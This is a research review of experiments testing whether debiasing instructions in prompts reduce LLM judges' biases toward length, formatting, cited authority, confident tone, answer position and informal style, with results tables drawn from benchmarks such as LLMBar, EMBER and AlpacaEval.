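The choice of judge mattered much more than a warning about length. On these items, Yang and colleagues measured .202 for Llama-3.1-8B, .716 for GPT-4o and .760 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.6 scored .940 and gpt-oss-120b scored .950 with Yin and colleagues' standard prompt. Some of this difference may come from the prompts, and a large part is probably due to newer models reasoning through the problem before they answer. Still, the two Claude models are 18 points apart, while the largest gain from a warning about length was 1.4 points.

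### Rules that tell the judge what to look for

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that a few added sentences can help. It introduces LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of outputs in which only one output does what the user asked. In 100 pairs, taken from existing datasets and cleaned up, the outputs differ in ordinary ways. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning the wrong output tends to look better. In one of these, the user asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The right output is "96", and the wrong one is a polished explanation of how to calculate the surface area of any cube.

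The plain prompt asks the judge to select the better output. The other version adds three rules:

- Judge first whether the output precisely carries out the instruction, and only then consider helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and so on.
- Outputs should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for.
- Avoid any potential bias and be objective. The example given is the order of the outputs.

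None of these rules is an instruction to ignore length or formatting. The second rule is related to length, but it requires the judge to treat unrequested material as a fault, which is different from ignoring length. In one adversarial pair, the user asks what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. One output answers that there was an independence referendum. The other describes the region's location, culture and politics in a paragraph that doesn't mention the referendum. A judge that follows the second rule should count that paragraph against the output.

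The table shows accuracy in percent for the six judges. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs: plain prompt | Ordinary pairs: with rules | Adversarial pairs: plain prompt | Adversarial pairs: with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 73.1 | 80.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Falcon-180B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 47.6 | 51.4 |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 82.5 | 84.0 | 39.0 | 40.5 |
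| Llama 2 70B | 77.0 | 80.5 | 32.6 | 37.1 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 79.0 | 81.5 | 32.0 | 30.6 |

Five of the six judges improved on the adversarial pairs, GPT-4 the most, while the June version of ChatGPT got slightly worse. ChatGPT's scores are low partly because Zeng and colleagues had filtered out most of the candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges got right. GPT-4 did no worse on the ordinary pairs, as it would have if it were merely marking down polished answers. Adding one or two worked examples to the rules did not improve results further.

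The adversarial pairs fall into four groups, and GPT-4's gain is very uneven across them. It judged each pair in both orders, which makes 638 verdicts. With the rules, 63 more of these were right:

- 39 of the 63 came from pairs in which the wrong output answers a similar instruction taken from the same dataset, as with the cube (268 verdicts).
- 18 came from pairs in which it answers a similar instruction that GPT-4 had made up (184 verdicts).
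- 5 came from pairs that the researchers wrote by hand (92 verdicts).
- 1 came from pairs in which GPT-4 had written an output that looks good but is unhelpful or incorrect (94 verdicts).

About 90% of the improvement therefore came from outputs that answer the wrong question. The first rule addresses this mistake by telling the judge to check whether the output does what the user asked before considering anything else. The rules raised the number of correct verdicts by only one among the 47 pairs where the wrong output attempts the right task and mainly looks better than it is. Because that group is small and GPT-4 may have an advantage in judging its own decoys, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

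I count this as evidence for the positive form of the instruction. A criterion helps when it separates the two answers and the judge wasn't already applying it. However, Zeng and colleagues added all three rules at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, and they didn't test the request to avoid bias on its own.

This may help explain the difference from the maths experiments. Yin and colleagues' standard prompt already includes the right criterion, so the bias-aware prompt adds little except the warning, whereas the rules add a criterion to the plain LLMBar prompt, which has none.

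### Grading the polish separately

In *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, a 2024 paper separate from the one on JudgeBiasBench, Zhou, Huang and colleagues tried something that can look like a debiasing instruction but works quite differently. They don't ask the judge to ignore surface quality. They ask it to grade surface quality on its own, and then subtract that grade from the overall one:

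$$\text{final score} = N(P) - \alpha N(Q)$$

$P$ is the judge's ordinary score for an answer, $Q$ is its score for superficial qualities such as fluency, length and an engaging tone, and $N$ puts both on the same scale. The factor $\alpha$ sets how much of the second score to subtract. The subtraction corrects for the superficial qualities, so the judge doesn't have to estimate what its verdict would have been without them.

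They tested three wordings of the second prompt on LLMBar, with a later version of GPT-4. Average accuracy over the four adversarial groups rose from 59.4% to between 65.7% and 66.6%, a gain of 6 to 7 points, which is close to what the rules achieved. But accuracy on the ordinary pairs fell with all three wordings, from 88.0% to between 82.0% and 83.5%, whereas GPT-4 had gained 2 points there with the rules. The comparison with the rules is loose because the two experiments used different model versions and baselines.

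The size of the subtraction matters too. As Zhou and colleagues raised $\alpha$, accuracy on the adversarial pairs first improved while accuracy on the ordinary ones held steady. Beyond about 0.8, both fell. Their explanation is that people want detail, fluency and a suitable form in an answer, so a judge shouldn't exclude them entirely. An instruction in a prompt has no equivalent of $\alpha$, so someone who writes "ignore length" can't specify how strongly the judge should apply it and would have to test several wordings to find out what each one does.

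### Code judges

Code would be a good place to test a debiasing instruction, because comments, variable names and unused functions don't affect whether a program works. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied how such features sway LLM judges. They used code in five programming languages, with 200 problems per language and one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They gave the judge a definition of correctness and told it to reason through the program's logic and return a verdict of correct or incorrect. They didn't test any prompt that tells the judge to ignore anything.

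The judges were still easy to sway. The study's closest test of verbosity bias was padding programs with unused functions. Adding one such function had no consistent effect across judges. When Moon and colleagues added six to Python programs, which made the incorrect ones about four times as long, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 44.9% on incorrect programs and rose from 79.7% to 88.2% on correct ones. The judge had become more likely to call any program correct. Naming the criterion was not enough to prevent this, although the padding may have made the programs harder to follow as well as longer.

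The one remedy they tried was to have the model write test cases first and then reason through the program with them. Over the six kinds of superficial change, the average shift in accuracy fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points on incorrect programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. When the change was a single unused function, there was no real improvement, because the shift fell from 6.7 to 5.2 points on incorrect programs but grew from 1.9 to 4.0 on correct ones.

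The remedy also lowered accuracy on the unaltered programs from 71.6% to about 66.8%, so the judge became somewhat steadier but less accurate. A plain instruction to disregard comments, names and unused code would have taken less effort to try. It would also be easier to follow than an instruction to ignore length in essays, since the judge can identify an unused function without deciding how much credit it deserves.

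### Open-ended answers

Direct tests of the instruction on open-ended answers are rare, even though people most often write it for judging such answers. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to creative writing or open dialogue. LLMBar includes some open-ended requests, but its rules for the judge don't include an instruction to ignore length or formatting. Soumik didn't test such an instruction either.

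The results on maths are a poor guide to how a judge compares two travel blogs, because there is no right answer to check the blogs against. An instruction can therefore change the verdict more easily. It could improve the judgement, or it could make the judge undervalue detail that readers want.

Soumik's padded pairs and truncation controls could show whether an instruction corrects the judge's bias towards padding or makes it disregard everything associated with length. In the first case, the judge would stop favouring padding but still choose the full answer over the truncated one nearly every time. In the second, it would pick the full answer only about half the time.

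Such a test would need more pairs than Soumik's 75, but it wouldn't be expensive. A test with 300 pairs of each kind, five judges, two prompts and both orders would require 12,000 verdicts. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues report for current judges, those would cost between about $4 and $87.

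## Experiments with and without the instruction on order, confident tone and cited authority

The warnings made no difference for length and formatting, but they worked much better against invented citations. Yin and colleagues tested the same three judges in the same way for authority, confidence and position bias. The table gives accuracy for the first two and order consistency for position bias.

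| Bias | Judge | Standard prompt | Bias-aware prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | .788 | .906 | +11.8 |
| Authority | gpt-oss-120b | .712 | .828 | +11.6 |
| Authority | Gemma 4 26B | .510 | .748 | +23.8 |
| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.6 | .990 | .990 | 0 |
| Confidence | gpt-oss-120b | .924 | .960 | +3.6 |
| Confidence | Gemma 4 26B | .928 | .964 | +3.6 |
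| Order | Claude Opus 4.6 | .874 | .856 | -1.8 |
| Order | gpt-oss-120b | .800 | .839 | +3.9 |
| Order | Gemma 4 26B | .837 | .864 | +2.7 |

### Invented citations

On authority, the bias-aware prompt reduced each judge's errors by 40% to 56%. The reduction is statistically significant for every judge (McNemar's test, p < 0.001), even on the least favourable reading of the totals, in which the prompt fixed every old error and all the remaining errors are new. On confidence, Claude made only 5 errors without the prompt, and the other two judges' errors fell by about half with it (p ≤ 0.03 on the same reading).

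The judges probably had the knowledge to answer most of the questions correctly. The authority and confidence items both come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. Claude got 495 of 500 items right when the wrong answer was merely boastful, but only 394 when the wrong answer cited a source. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of its 106 errors on the authority items.

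The warning against authority bias states that citations and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct, and that a casual or unsure answer may still be right. The bias-aware prompt also changes the criterion slightly. It instructs the judge to choose the output that is "factually correct and truthful", whereas the standard prompt calls for the correct answer to the question. Some of the gain may come from that change, especially on questions with a false premise.

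As with the formatting items, the answer with the feature is always wrong. The gain therefore shows that the warning makes judges more resistant to false claims with citations, but not that they can still give credit to a good source.

### The Wakefield example

One authority item asks what link Wakefield's autism paper in the medical journal *Lancet* confirmed. The correct option says the writer believes there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but isn't totally sure. The wrong option says Wakefield documented a link in a 1998 *Lancet* paper. The journal did publish that paper, but the research was fraudulent and the paper was later retracted.

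With the warning, the judge chose the correct option. The second-pass review failed on the same item. In that method, the judge gives a verdict with the standard prompt, writes an analysis of whether bias influenced it, and then decides again. In its analysis, the judge noted that the research was fraudulent and that the paper had confirmed nothing, but also that the wrong option answered the question more directly. It concluded that its first verdict rested on relevance, not on authority, so it reported no bias and kept the wrong verdict.

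A judge given the warning has to decide which answer is true, while the reviewer has to determine why an earlier verdict came out as it did. That is harder because the reviewer sees only which option the judge chose, not the reasoning behind it. The review prompt also requires "clear, specific evidence" of bias and classes ambiguous cases as unbiased. The reviewer can nearly always attribute the choice to relevance instead of bias, because even a false answer usually addresses the question.

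Yin and colleagues describe this as the typical failure of the review on authority items. Of Claude's 106 errors, the warning fixed 62 and the review fixed 28. Judging from the totals, the warning also turned 3 correct verdicts into wrong ones, while the review did not change any correct verdicts. In the second pass, having Claude decide again which answer was true might have worked better than having it look for a motive.

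### A warning on harder questions

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested a broader warning on five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their system prompt has four short paragraphs, which tell the judge to make up its own mind before considering popular opinion, check facts instead of trusting experts, pay equal attention to every option regardless of its position, and ignore irrelevant details.

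The experiments used two tasks. Truthy-DPO consists of pairs of answers with a known human preference. The Chemistry task has exam questions with ten options each, so it is closer to answering questions than to grading answers. The authority condition added a statement that lends expert support to a wrong answer. In the bandwagon condition, the statement was that most people favoured the wrong answer. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models.

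| Added statement | Task | Without the statement | With the statement | With the statement and the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert support | Chemistry | .55 | .39 | .53 |
| Expert support | Truthy-DPO | .65 | .64 | .66 |
| Majority opinion | Chemistry | .50 | .50 | .48 |
| Majority opinion | Truthy-DPO | .64 | .47 | .66 |

Where the statement did damage, the warning repaired nearly all of it on average, and it changed little elsewhere. We would expect this pattern from a successful debiasing instruction. A prompt that just made the models more careful would probably have raised the figures in all four rows.

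The averages hide large differences between models, though. With expert support for a wrong option in Chemistry, the warning raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from .20 to .43, slightly above its score without the statement. DeepSeek-V3 rose only from .20 to .24, although it had scored .51 without the statement. The measurements are also noisy. GPT-4o scored .53 on unaltered Chemistry questions in two of the experiments and .30 in another, so a change of a few points for a single model means little.

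The same warning did not reduce the effect of answer order. On Truthy-DPO, the models averaged .70 when the preferred answer came first and .74 when it came second. With the warning, the averages were .68 and .74. In Chemistry, the gap between having the correct option first and having it last grew from 8 points to 9.

Appeals to experts still sway newer judges. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, put such appeals into 200 factual questions and measured accuracies from .505 for DeepSeek-V3 to .820 for Kimi-K2.5 across nine models. They call prompt-based debiasing brittle across bias types. They don't tell their second, auditing model that bias may be present because they expect such a warning to create a bias in the opposite direction, though they didn't measure this effect.

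### Confident and hedged wording

The confidence items of Yin and colleagues always pair a boastful wrong answer with a correct one that is plain or hesitant, so a judge could do badly on them because it favors boasting or because it penalizes doubt. EMBER, the benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), separates these two causes by adding phrases such as "I am confident" or "I'm not sure" to both correct and incorrect answers, without changing what they claim.

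Most of the bias was against hesitant answers, and confident phrases didn't help. Given a reference answer to compare with, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of 844 correct answers in their plain form, 91.2% with a confident phrase and 73.7% with a hesitant one. People judging a sample of 100 answers were about 87% accurate with all three wordings.

The study also tested a one-sentence warning on Llama-3-70B: "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving." Epistemic markers are words that signal how sure the writer is. The comparison task has 823 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and each pair is judged in both orders. The table shows accuracy in percent.

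| Correct answer / incorrect answer | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain / plain | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| Confident / hesitant | 93.5 | 91.9 |
| Hesitant / confident | 75.8 | 78.9 |
| Plain / hesitant | 95.5 | 94.6 |
| Hesitant / plain | 72.0 | 74.1 |

The benchmark has pairs in both directions, so a judge can't do well by always distrusting confidence. The warning reduced the gap between the two mixed pairings of confident and hesitant answers from 17.7 points to 13.0, removing about a quarter of the bias. For plain against hesitant answers, it removed about an eighth. Accuracy on the plain pairs hardly changed, which suggests that the warning did little harm.

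When the judge checked single answers against a reference, the warning didn't help hesitant correct answers. Adding a hesitant phrase lowered the acceptance of correct answers by 3.0 points without the warning and by 4.3 points with it. The study concludes that the warning makes judges more robust but doesn't solve the problem. The claim that it makes them more robust is better supported for comparisons than for single answers.

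The wording may explain why this warning had less effect than the one from Yin and colleagues. "May be deceiving" doesn't specify a direction, so a judge could take it as a reason to be suspicious of a hesitant answer. Yin and colleagues explicitly told the judge not to penalise phrases like "I think". But the judges, questions and answer pairs also differ between the experiments, and nobody seems to have tried both warnings on the same items.

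Hesitant wording also lowers scores outside benchmarks. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues had seven models grade answers to job interview questions on a five-point scale. Each answer had a confident and a hedged version with the same content. The confident versions averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, about 20% lower. Three debiasing methods narrowed the gap overall, but while some models improved a lot, others kept their bias or became more biased.

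Whether tone should count depends on the task. If a model answers a factual question correctly but adds "I'm not sure", a judge of correctness should ignore those words. But a judge that is supposed to reward honesty about uncertainty has to grade them, so telling it to ignore them would be a mistake.

### Why people swap the answers

Users can reduce the effect of order without relying on the judge to follow an instruction. They run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the two answers, and accept the verdict only if the same answer wins both times. Otherwise, they record a tie. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also runs every pair in both orders. On a sample of 1,120 pairs, the two verdicts from three small judges didn't match in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama-3-8B.

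A simple model shows why this works. Let $q$ be how much better the judge finds answer A than answer B, and let $p$ be the bonus it gives to whichever answer comes first. A's advantage in the two orders is then

$$s_1 = q + p, \qquad s_2 = q - p, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(s_1 + s_2) = q$$

The bonus cancels whatever its size, even if it is negative because the judge prefers the second answer. If the judge returns only verdicts, the two verdicts agree when $|q| > |p|$, and they then have the right sign. When the bonus is larger, the verdicts contradict each other and the pair becomes a tie. The model requires the bonus to be the same in both orders, which is only roughly true.

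An instruction is meant to reduce $p$, which requires the judge to recognise its own preference and correct for it. Even when the user swaps the answers, the instruction can reduce the number of contradictions and so leave more pairs with a winner. In the results of Yin and colleagues, that would mean about four more decided pairs per 100 for gpt-oss-120b, three more for Gemma and two fewer for Claude. If the user collects only one verdict per pair, putting the answers in random order prevents a position bias from favouring one model over another, but individual verdicts can still be wrong.

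The changes in consistency may be partly noise. Three runs of nearly the same second-pass method on Claude gave .912, .918 and .926, so a drop of 1.8 points with the warning isn't very surprising. The position prompt also adds two rules about following the user's instruction. These are almost the same as the rules that helped on LLMBar, and they could affect consistency by themselves.

Its warning is also one-sided, because it describes position bias as a preference for the first answer and tells the judge to reconsider if it leans that way. That fits the judges of 2023, since Zheng and colleagues found that most of them favoured the first answer, but several newer judges favour the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the verdicts that changed with the order of the answers on SummEval, a collection of graded summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases, and it chose the second answer in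 both orders in 794 of them and the first answer in both orders in one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second in 273 of 329 cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 cases and a much weaker lean. Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise found that reasoning models tend to favour the last option on preference data.

For a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5, a warning against favouring the first answer could make the bias worse. This might have happened with Claude Opus 4.6, but the consistency figures don't show which place it favoured. Using a neutral warning, or running a quick test to see which place the judge favours before writing the warning, would avoid the problem.

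Reasoning before the verdict seems to help more than the warning. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, gave Qwen3-4B the same prompt with its reasoning mode off and on, and order consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two categories, including reasoning tasks, where consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, presumably because working out the answer makes it easier to choose between the responses. Yin and colleagues ran their three judges with default reasoning, so their baseline already included some of this benefit.

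On 200 items from LLMBar, where one answer is always right, Soumik found that swapping the order of the answers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from .734 to .623 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from .835 to .760. Accuracy fell largely because Soumik scores a tie as an error, so a judge that is right in one order and wrong in the other gets no credit.

### Almost no position bias, yet inconsistent verdicts

Soumik measured a position bias of at most 0.04 for five judges, while the judges tested by Yin and colleagues gave contradictory verdicts on 13% to 20% of pairs with the standard prompt. These results can both be right because the two tests measure different things.

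Soumik's test shows the judge two identical answers, so a judge can detect the match and declare a tie, however strongly it favours one position when the answers differ. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 did this despite a strong position bias on real pairs. Yin and colleagues used real answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models, and didn't allow ties, so their judges had to pick a winner even when the answers were about equally good.

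Soumik's score is also signed, so preferences for the first and second positions cancel out. Consistency, however, falls with every contradiction, including those that come only from ordinary instability between reruns.

Soumik's results on 400 real pairs from MT-Bench show both patterns in the same judges. Swapping the answers increased the number of ties from 12 to 54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 14 to 83 for GPT-4o. Of the Gemini 2.5 Pro verdicts that became ties, 34 had gone to the first answer and 8 to the second. So about 10% of its verdicts changed, but its net lean towards the first answer was only about 26 pairs, or +0.065 on the signed scale. The same rough calculation gives between +0.02 and +0.06 for the other four judges.

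A judge can therefore have a small average lean toward one position and still give many verdicts that change with the order. For a benchmark that randomises the order over thousands of pairs, the average lean is what matters, and randomising mostly cancels it. In training data, each contradictory verdict could become a wrong label.

### What might separate these biases from length

One hypothesis is that a warning works when the judge can identify the words that carry the feature and ignore them. A fake citation or a boast takes up a few words, and the claim remains without them. Length can't be traced to particular words in this way, because it isn't separate from the content. The order of the answers isn't in the text of either one, so the judge has no words to ignore there either.

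The results of Zhou and colleagues fit this. Their six general-purpose judges had no warning about a specific bias, and all six lost more correct verdicts to length than to citations or an assertive tone. For o4-mini, the losses were 30.5% for length, 5.6% for citations and 10.3% for assertive tone. Judges may already discount the features that are easy to isolate. Losses to position showed no clear pattern, ranging from 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 52.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

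But some instructions failed even though the feature was easy to name. The warning against headings, LaTeX and boxed answers didn't help. An irrelevant sentence, such as one announcing that an answer will go hiking at the weekend, is even easier to name. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiment, Llama 3.3 scored .45 on Truthy-DPO when such a sentence was in the better answer and .73 when it was in the worse one. With the instruction to filter out irrelevant details, it scored .44 and .74.

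A second hypothesis, which the maths items suggested, is that warnings work when the judge already knows the right answer. It also fits the formatted maths problems, but it has more trouble with the Chemistry results, where the warning restored most of the lost accuracy even though the models knew only about half of the answers. (They may have lost mainly questions that they could otherwise answer, in which case the two hypotheses agree.)

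The experiments so far can't separate these explanations because the type of bias and the type of question mostly vary together. A fairly easy test would be to add invented citations to wrong maths solutions and padding to false answers about common misconceptions. If the warning helped with the citations in maths but not with the padded misconceptions, that would favour the first hypothesis, and the opposite result would favour the second.

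## Graders that carry the instruction and still show the bias

Graders can still show a lot of bias even with a debiasing instruction in every prompt, especially when they grade essays. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Jadhav, Danve and Shaw told two models twice not to penalise style. Both still deducted between one and two points out of ten from essays in informal English.

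### Student answers in three styles

Jadhav and colleagues split the 60 questions evenly between maths, Python programming and argumentative essays. They wrote a correct answer to each in standard academic English, then rewrote it as three versions: one with grammar and spelling mistakes, one in informal language, and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. In one maths answer, the informal version begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", while the non-native version has "2x is becoming 8".

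The graders were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open-weight models from 2024. The prompt included a 1-to-10 scoring rubric and the two bans, one of which was "Do NOT penalize for informal language or non-standard English."

The table shows the average number of points the 20 essays lost when rewritten. Cohen's d is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses, and researchers usually call a d above 0.8 large.

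| Rewriting | Llama 3.3 70B: points lost | Cohen's d | Qwen 2.5 72B: points lost | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In maths and programming, the average change was about 0.07 points for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Only one of those 12 comparisons was significant (Qwen took 0.40 points off maths answers with non-native phrasing, p = 0.017), and at least one of 12 tests would come out significant by chance almost half the time.

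The effect size of 4.25 is so large mostly because the penalty was uniform. The models gave whole-number scores, so an average loss of 1.90 with that effect size is possible only if Llama took exactly two points off at least 16 of the 20 essays. Qwen's figures for non-native phrasing imply that it took one point off 18 essays and nothing off the other two. These look like standard deductions for how an essay is written. If slang had only made some arguments harder to follow, the losses would probably have varied more from essay to essay.

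### Why essays and not maths

Jadhav and colleagues call the difference between subjects a "subjectivity gradient". A grader can check that x = 4 regardless of the surrounding wording, but it has to judge an essay's argument as a whole. This fits the earlier experiments, in which judges resisted irrelevant features better when they could tell which answer was right.

However, the essays may have lost more points simply because more of their text changed. Rewriting changes nearly every sentence of an essay but keeps the equations in a maths answer and the code in a program.

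Both models also gave most maths answers nearly full marks, and their scores had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.00 for Llama and -0.04 for Qwen). The original answers were all good, with human scores from 7 to 10. A grader that gave every maths answer a 10 would have shown no style bias in this test, and because the dataset had no wrong answers, the test couldn't have shown that such a grader was useless.

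The essay result is solid for these two models, but the near-zero result for maths is weaker evidence that the instruction is reliable there.

### Does this show that prompting fails?

Jadhav and colleagues correctly conclude that explicit instructions did not prevent the bias. They also suggest that the bias is too deep in the model for a prompt to fix, and that reducing it will likely take fine-tuning, changes to the model or several models combined.

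The experiment doesn't support that second step. It had no run without the two bans, so the bans may have removed half of the original penalty or none of it. Another 480 verdicts would have been enough to find out. The study also didn't test fine-tuning or any of the other remedies, so it gives no reason to expect them to do better.

It is also unclear whether the correct deduction was zero. Schools commonly mark essays on register as well as argument, and a model trained on human writing has probably learned to do the same. Even so, the graders failed to follow the prompt's instruction to leave register out of the score.

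A better objection is that the informal essays may have been slightly worse arguments. An argument depends on small words that mark how certain a claim is or how one claim supports the next, and these are easy to lose when turning formal prose into slang. Jadhav and colleagues aimed to keep the content identical, but they assigned human scores to each question, not to each rewritten version, so we don't know whether people given the same prompt would have deducted points for the informal versions.

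The deductions for grammar mistakes, 0.60 and 0.30 points, are the safest estimate of pure style bias, because a misspelt word or a missing article rarely changes an argument. The larger deductions for informal language probably reflect both bias and some real loss of precision. Loss of precision is a less likely explanation for the deductions for non-native phrasing. These deductions also matter more for fairness, because students can't choose to write like native speakers the way they can often choose to write formally.

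### How often GPT-4 chose the longer answer

Remaining bias is harder to measure for length, because a longer answer often deserves to win. One way to measure it is to compare the judge's choices with people's. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses an LLM judge to compare each model's answers with a baseline's. Its developers collected four human verdicts on each of about 650 pairs of answers, then ran many LLM judges on the same pairs. People chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the two answers differed by more than 30 characters.

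The table shows GPT-4's results with different prompts and settings, mostly from an earlier version of the AlpacaEval documentation. Agreement is with the majority human verdict.

| Evaluator | What GPT-4 had to produce | Random order? | Chose the longer answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | The preferred answer, for five pairs at once | Yes | 60% | 66.4% |
| AlpacaEval | A ranking of the two answers | Yes | 68% | 69.2% |
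| Aviary | A ranking | No | 70% | 69.1% |
| Aviary, improved | A ranking | Yes | 73% | 69.8% |
| Vicuna/LMSYS | Two scores from 1 to 10, then an explanation | No | 74% | 63.2% |
| AlpacaEval with function calling | A ranking in a fixed data format | Yes | 75% | 71.0% |
| One person | | | 64% | 65.7% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | | | 100% | 62.2% |

The 74% shouldn't count as a failure of the length instruction, because this evaluator probably used an older prompt than the MT-Bench one, which tells the judge not to let length influence its comparisons. AlpacaEval's developers label the evaluator "Vicuna/lmsys" and describe a prompt that asks for scores first and an explanation afterwards. The MT-Bench prompt asks for a short explanation first and then a verdict for one answer or a tie. According to *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) by LMSYS, the research group behind MT-Bench,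 the group had already built a GPT-4 grading pipeline for its chatbot Vicuna before the MT-Bench paper. The description fits that pipeline better.

Even if the prompt had included the sentence, the comparison would have been hard to interpret. Unlike most of the others, the evaluator also uses numerical scores, has GPT-4 give its explanation only after its decision, and keeps the answers in a fixed order. If one of the two models tends to write longer answers, a fixed order can make a preference for one position look like a preference for length.

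The output format may matter as much as the wording. AlpacaEval's own evaluator chose the longer answer 68% of the time in its ordinary version and 75% of the time with function calling, which makes the model fill in a fixed data structure. The developers later found that the format affected GPT-4 Turbo too. They had it return a single token and used its probabilities instead of a yes-or-no preference. To their surprise, this reduced the preference for longer answers, even though neither this change nor function calling involved telling the judge anything about length.

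In one comparison, the developers reworded Aviary's prompt to reduce the preference for longer answers. The fairest baseline is the improved Aviary evaluator, because it also randomises the order and runs at a lower temperature than the original. The preference for longer answers fell from 73% to 68%, about halfway to the human rate, while agreement with people barely changed (69.8% to 69.2%). With around 650 pairs, a five-point difference is probably not just noise. The result suggests that wording can help, but the developers don't specify in the documentation which words they changed, so it isn't evidence that telling the judge to ignore length works.

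### Is the human rate the right target?

A judge that chooses the longer answer 64% of the time doesn't necessarily choose the same answers as people. ChatGPT, with essentially the same prompt as AlpacaEval's GPT-4 evaluator, picked the longer answer only 59% of the time, but it agreed with the human majority on just 57.2% of pairs, less often than a rule that always picks the longer answer. The function-calling evaluator had both the strongest preference for length in the table and the highest agreement with people.

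On individual pairs, the Vicuna/LMSYS evaluator did hardly better than always choosing the longer answer, at least in the earlier version of the table (its agreement is 65.3% in a later version). But its ranking of nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking, the highest of any LLM judge in the later table. Nine models are too few for a precise comparison. Still, a judge can apparently favour length more than people do and rank models almost correctly, as long as the better models also tend to write longer answers. The ranking would no longer be reliable if someone trained a weak model to write long answers.

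AlpacaEval's developers don't treat the human rate of 64% as ideal either. It came from 16 crowd workers who, the developers think, often favoured style over factual accuracy, so it may include some verbosity bias. The developers recommend judges that choose the longer answer less than about 70% of the time, and they later added a statistical correction for length to the benchmark's scores.

### Prompts from published papers

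Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, tested many more prompts. They ran templates from 2023 and 2024 papers with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. Eight templates were for comparing summaries of Reddit posts, and ten were for comparing chatbot replies. Each task had 1,000 pairs, all with human preferences.

Their measure of length bias is essentially the one that Saito and colleagues used, but they correct it for unstable verdicts. If a judge reverses its verdict at random with probability $q$, its observed agreement $a$ moves towards one half, and the corrected agreement is

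$$\frac{a - q}{1 - 2q}$$

This matters most for GPT-3.5-turbo, which reversed about 8% of its verdicts on the summaries in a test with one of the templates, compared with about 3% for GPT-4o. Random reversals at an 8% rate would hide about a sixth of the bias.

All 54 combinations of model and template favoured longer answers more than people did. At least two of the templates tell the judge not to consider length. The one for the summaries begins "As a neutral observer", and the one for the conversations repeats much of the MT-Bench wording. For both tasks, Wei and colleagues also used a template from the MT-Bench paper, presumably its standard prompt for comparisons, which has the same instruction. Together these templates account for 12 combinations, all of which still favoured longer answers more than people did.

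It is harder to tell whether those 12 were less biased than the rest, because the tables in Wei and colleagues' paper list only the five most accurate templates for each model and task. Four of the 12 appear in those tables.

| Task | Judge | Template with the ban | Its length bias | Other four templates: range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | GPT-3.5-turbo | Neutral observer | 0.089 | 0.085 to 0.237 | 0.162 |
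| Summaries | GPT-4o | Neutral observer | 0.137 | 0.084 to 0.197 | 0.148 |
| Summaries | GPT-4o-mini | MT-Bench | 0.544 | 0.104 to 0.257 | 0.173 |
| Conversations | GPT-3.5-turbo | MT-Bench | 0.581 | 0.280 to 0.531 | 0.366 |

The bias was slightly below average with the neutral-observer template, but the difference is well within the noise. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the 95% interval is about -0.03 to +0.21, estimated from the variation between five sets of 200 pairs. The MT-Bench template had the highest length bias of the five in both its rows, and for GPT-4o-mini the gap is far too large to be noise. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people 54 percentage points more often when they had chosen the longer summary.

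This doesn't show that the ban backfires, because the templates differ in many other ways, and some of the others may also mention length. A more likely cause is the MT-Bench prompt's list of criteria, which tells the judge to consider depth and level of detail. Those criteria favor long summaries, but a good summary leaves out most of the detail. The neutral-observer template has a nearly identical ban but no such list. This explanation is only a guess, since the two templates never appear in the same table, but it could be tested by deleting only the list from the MT-Bench prompt, then only the ban.

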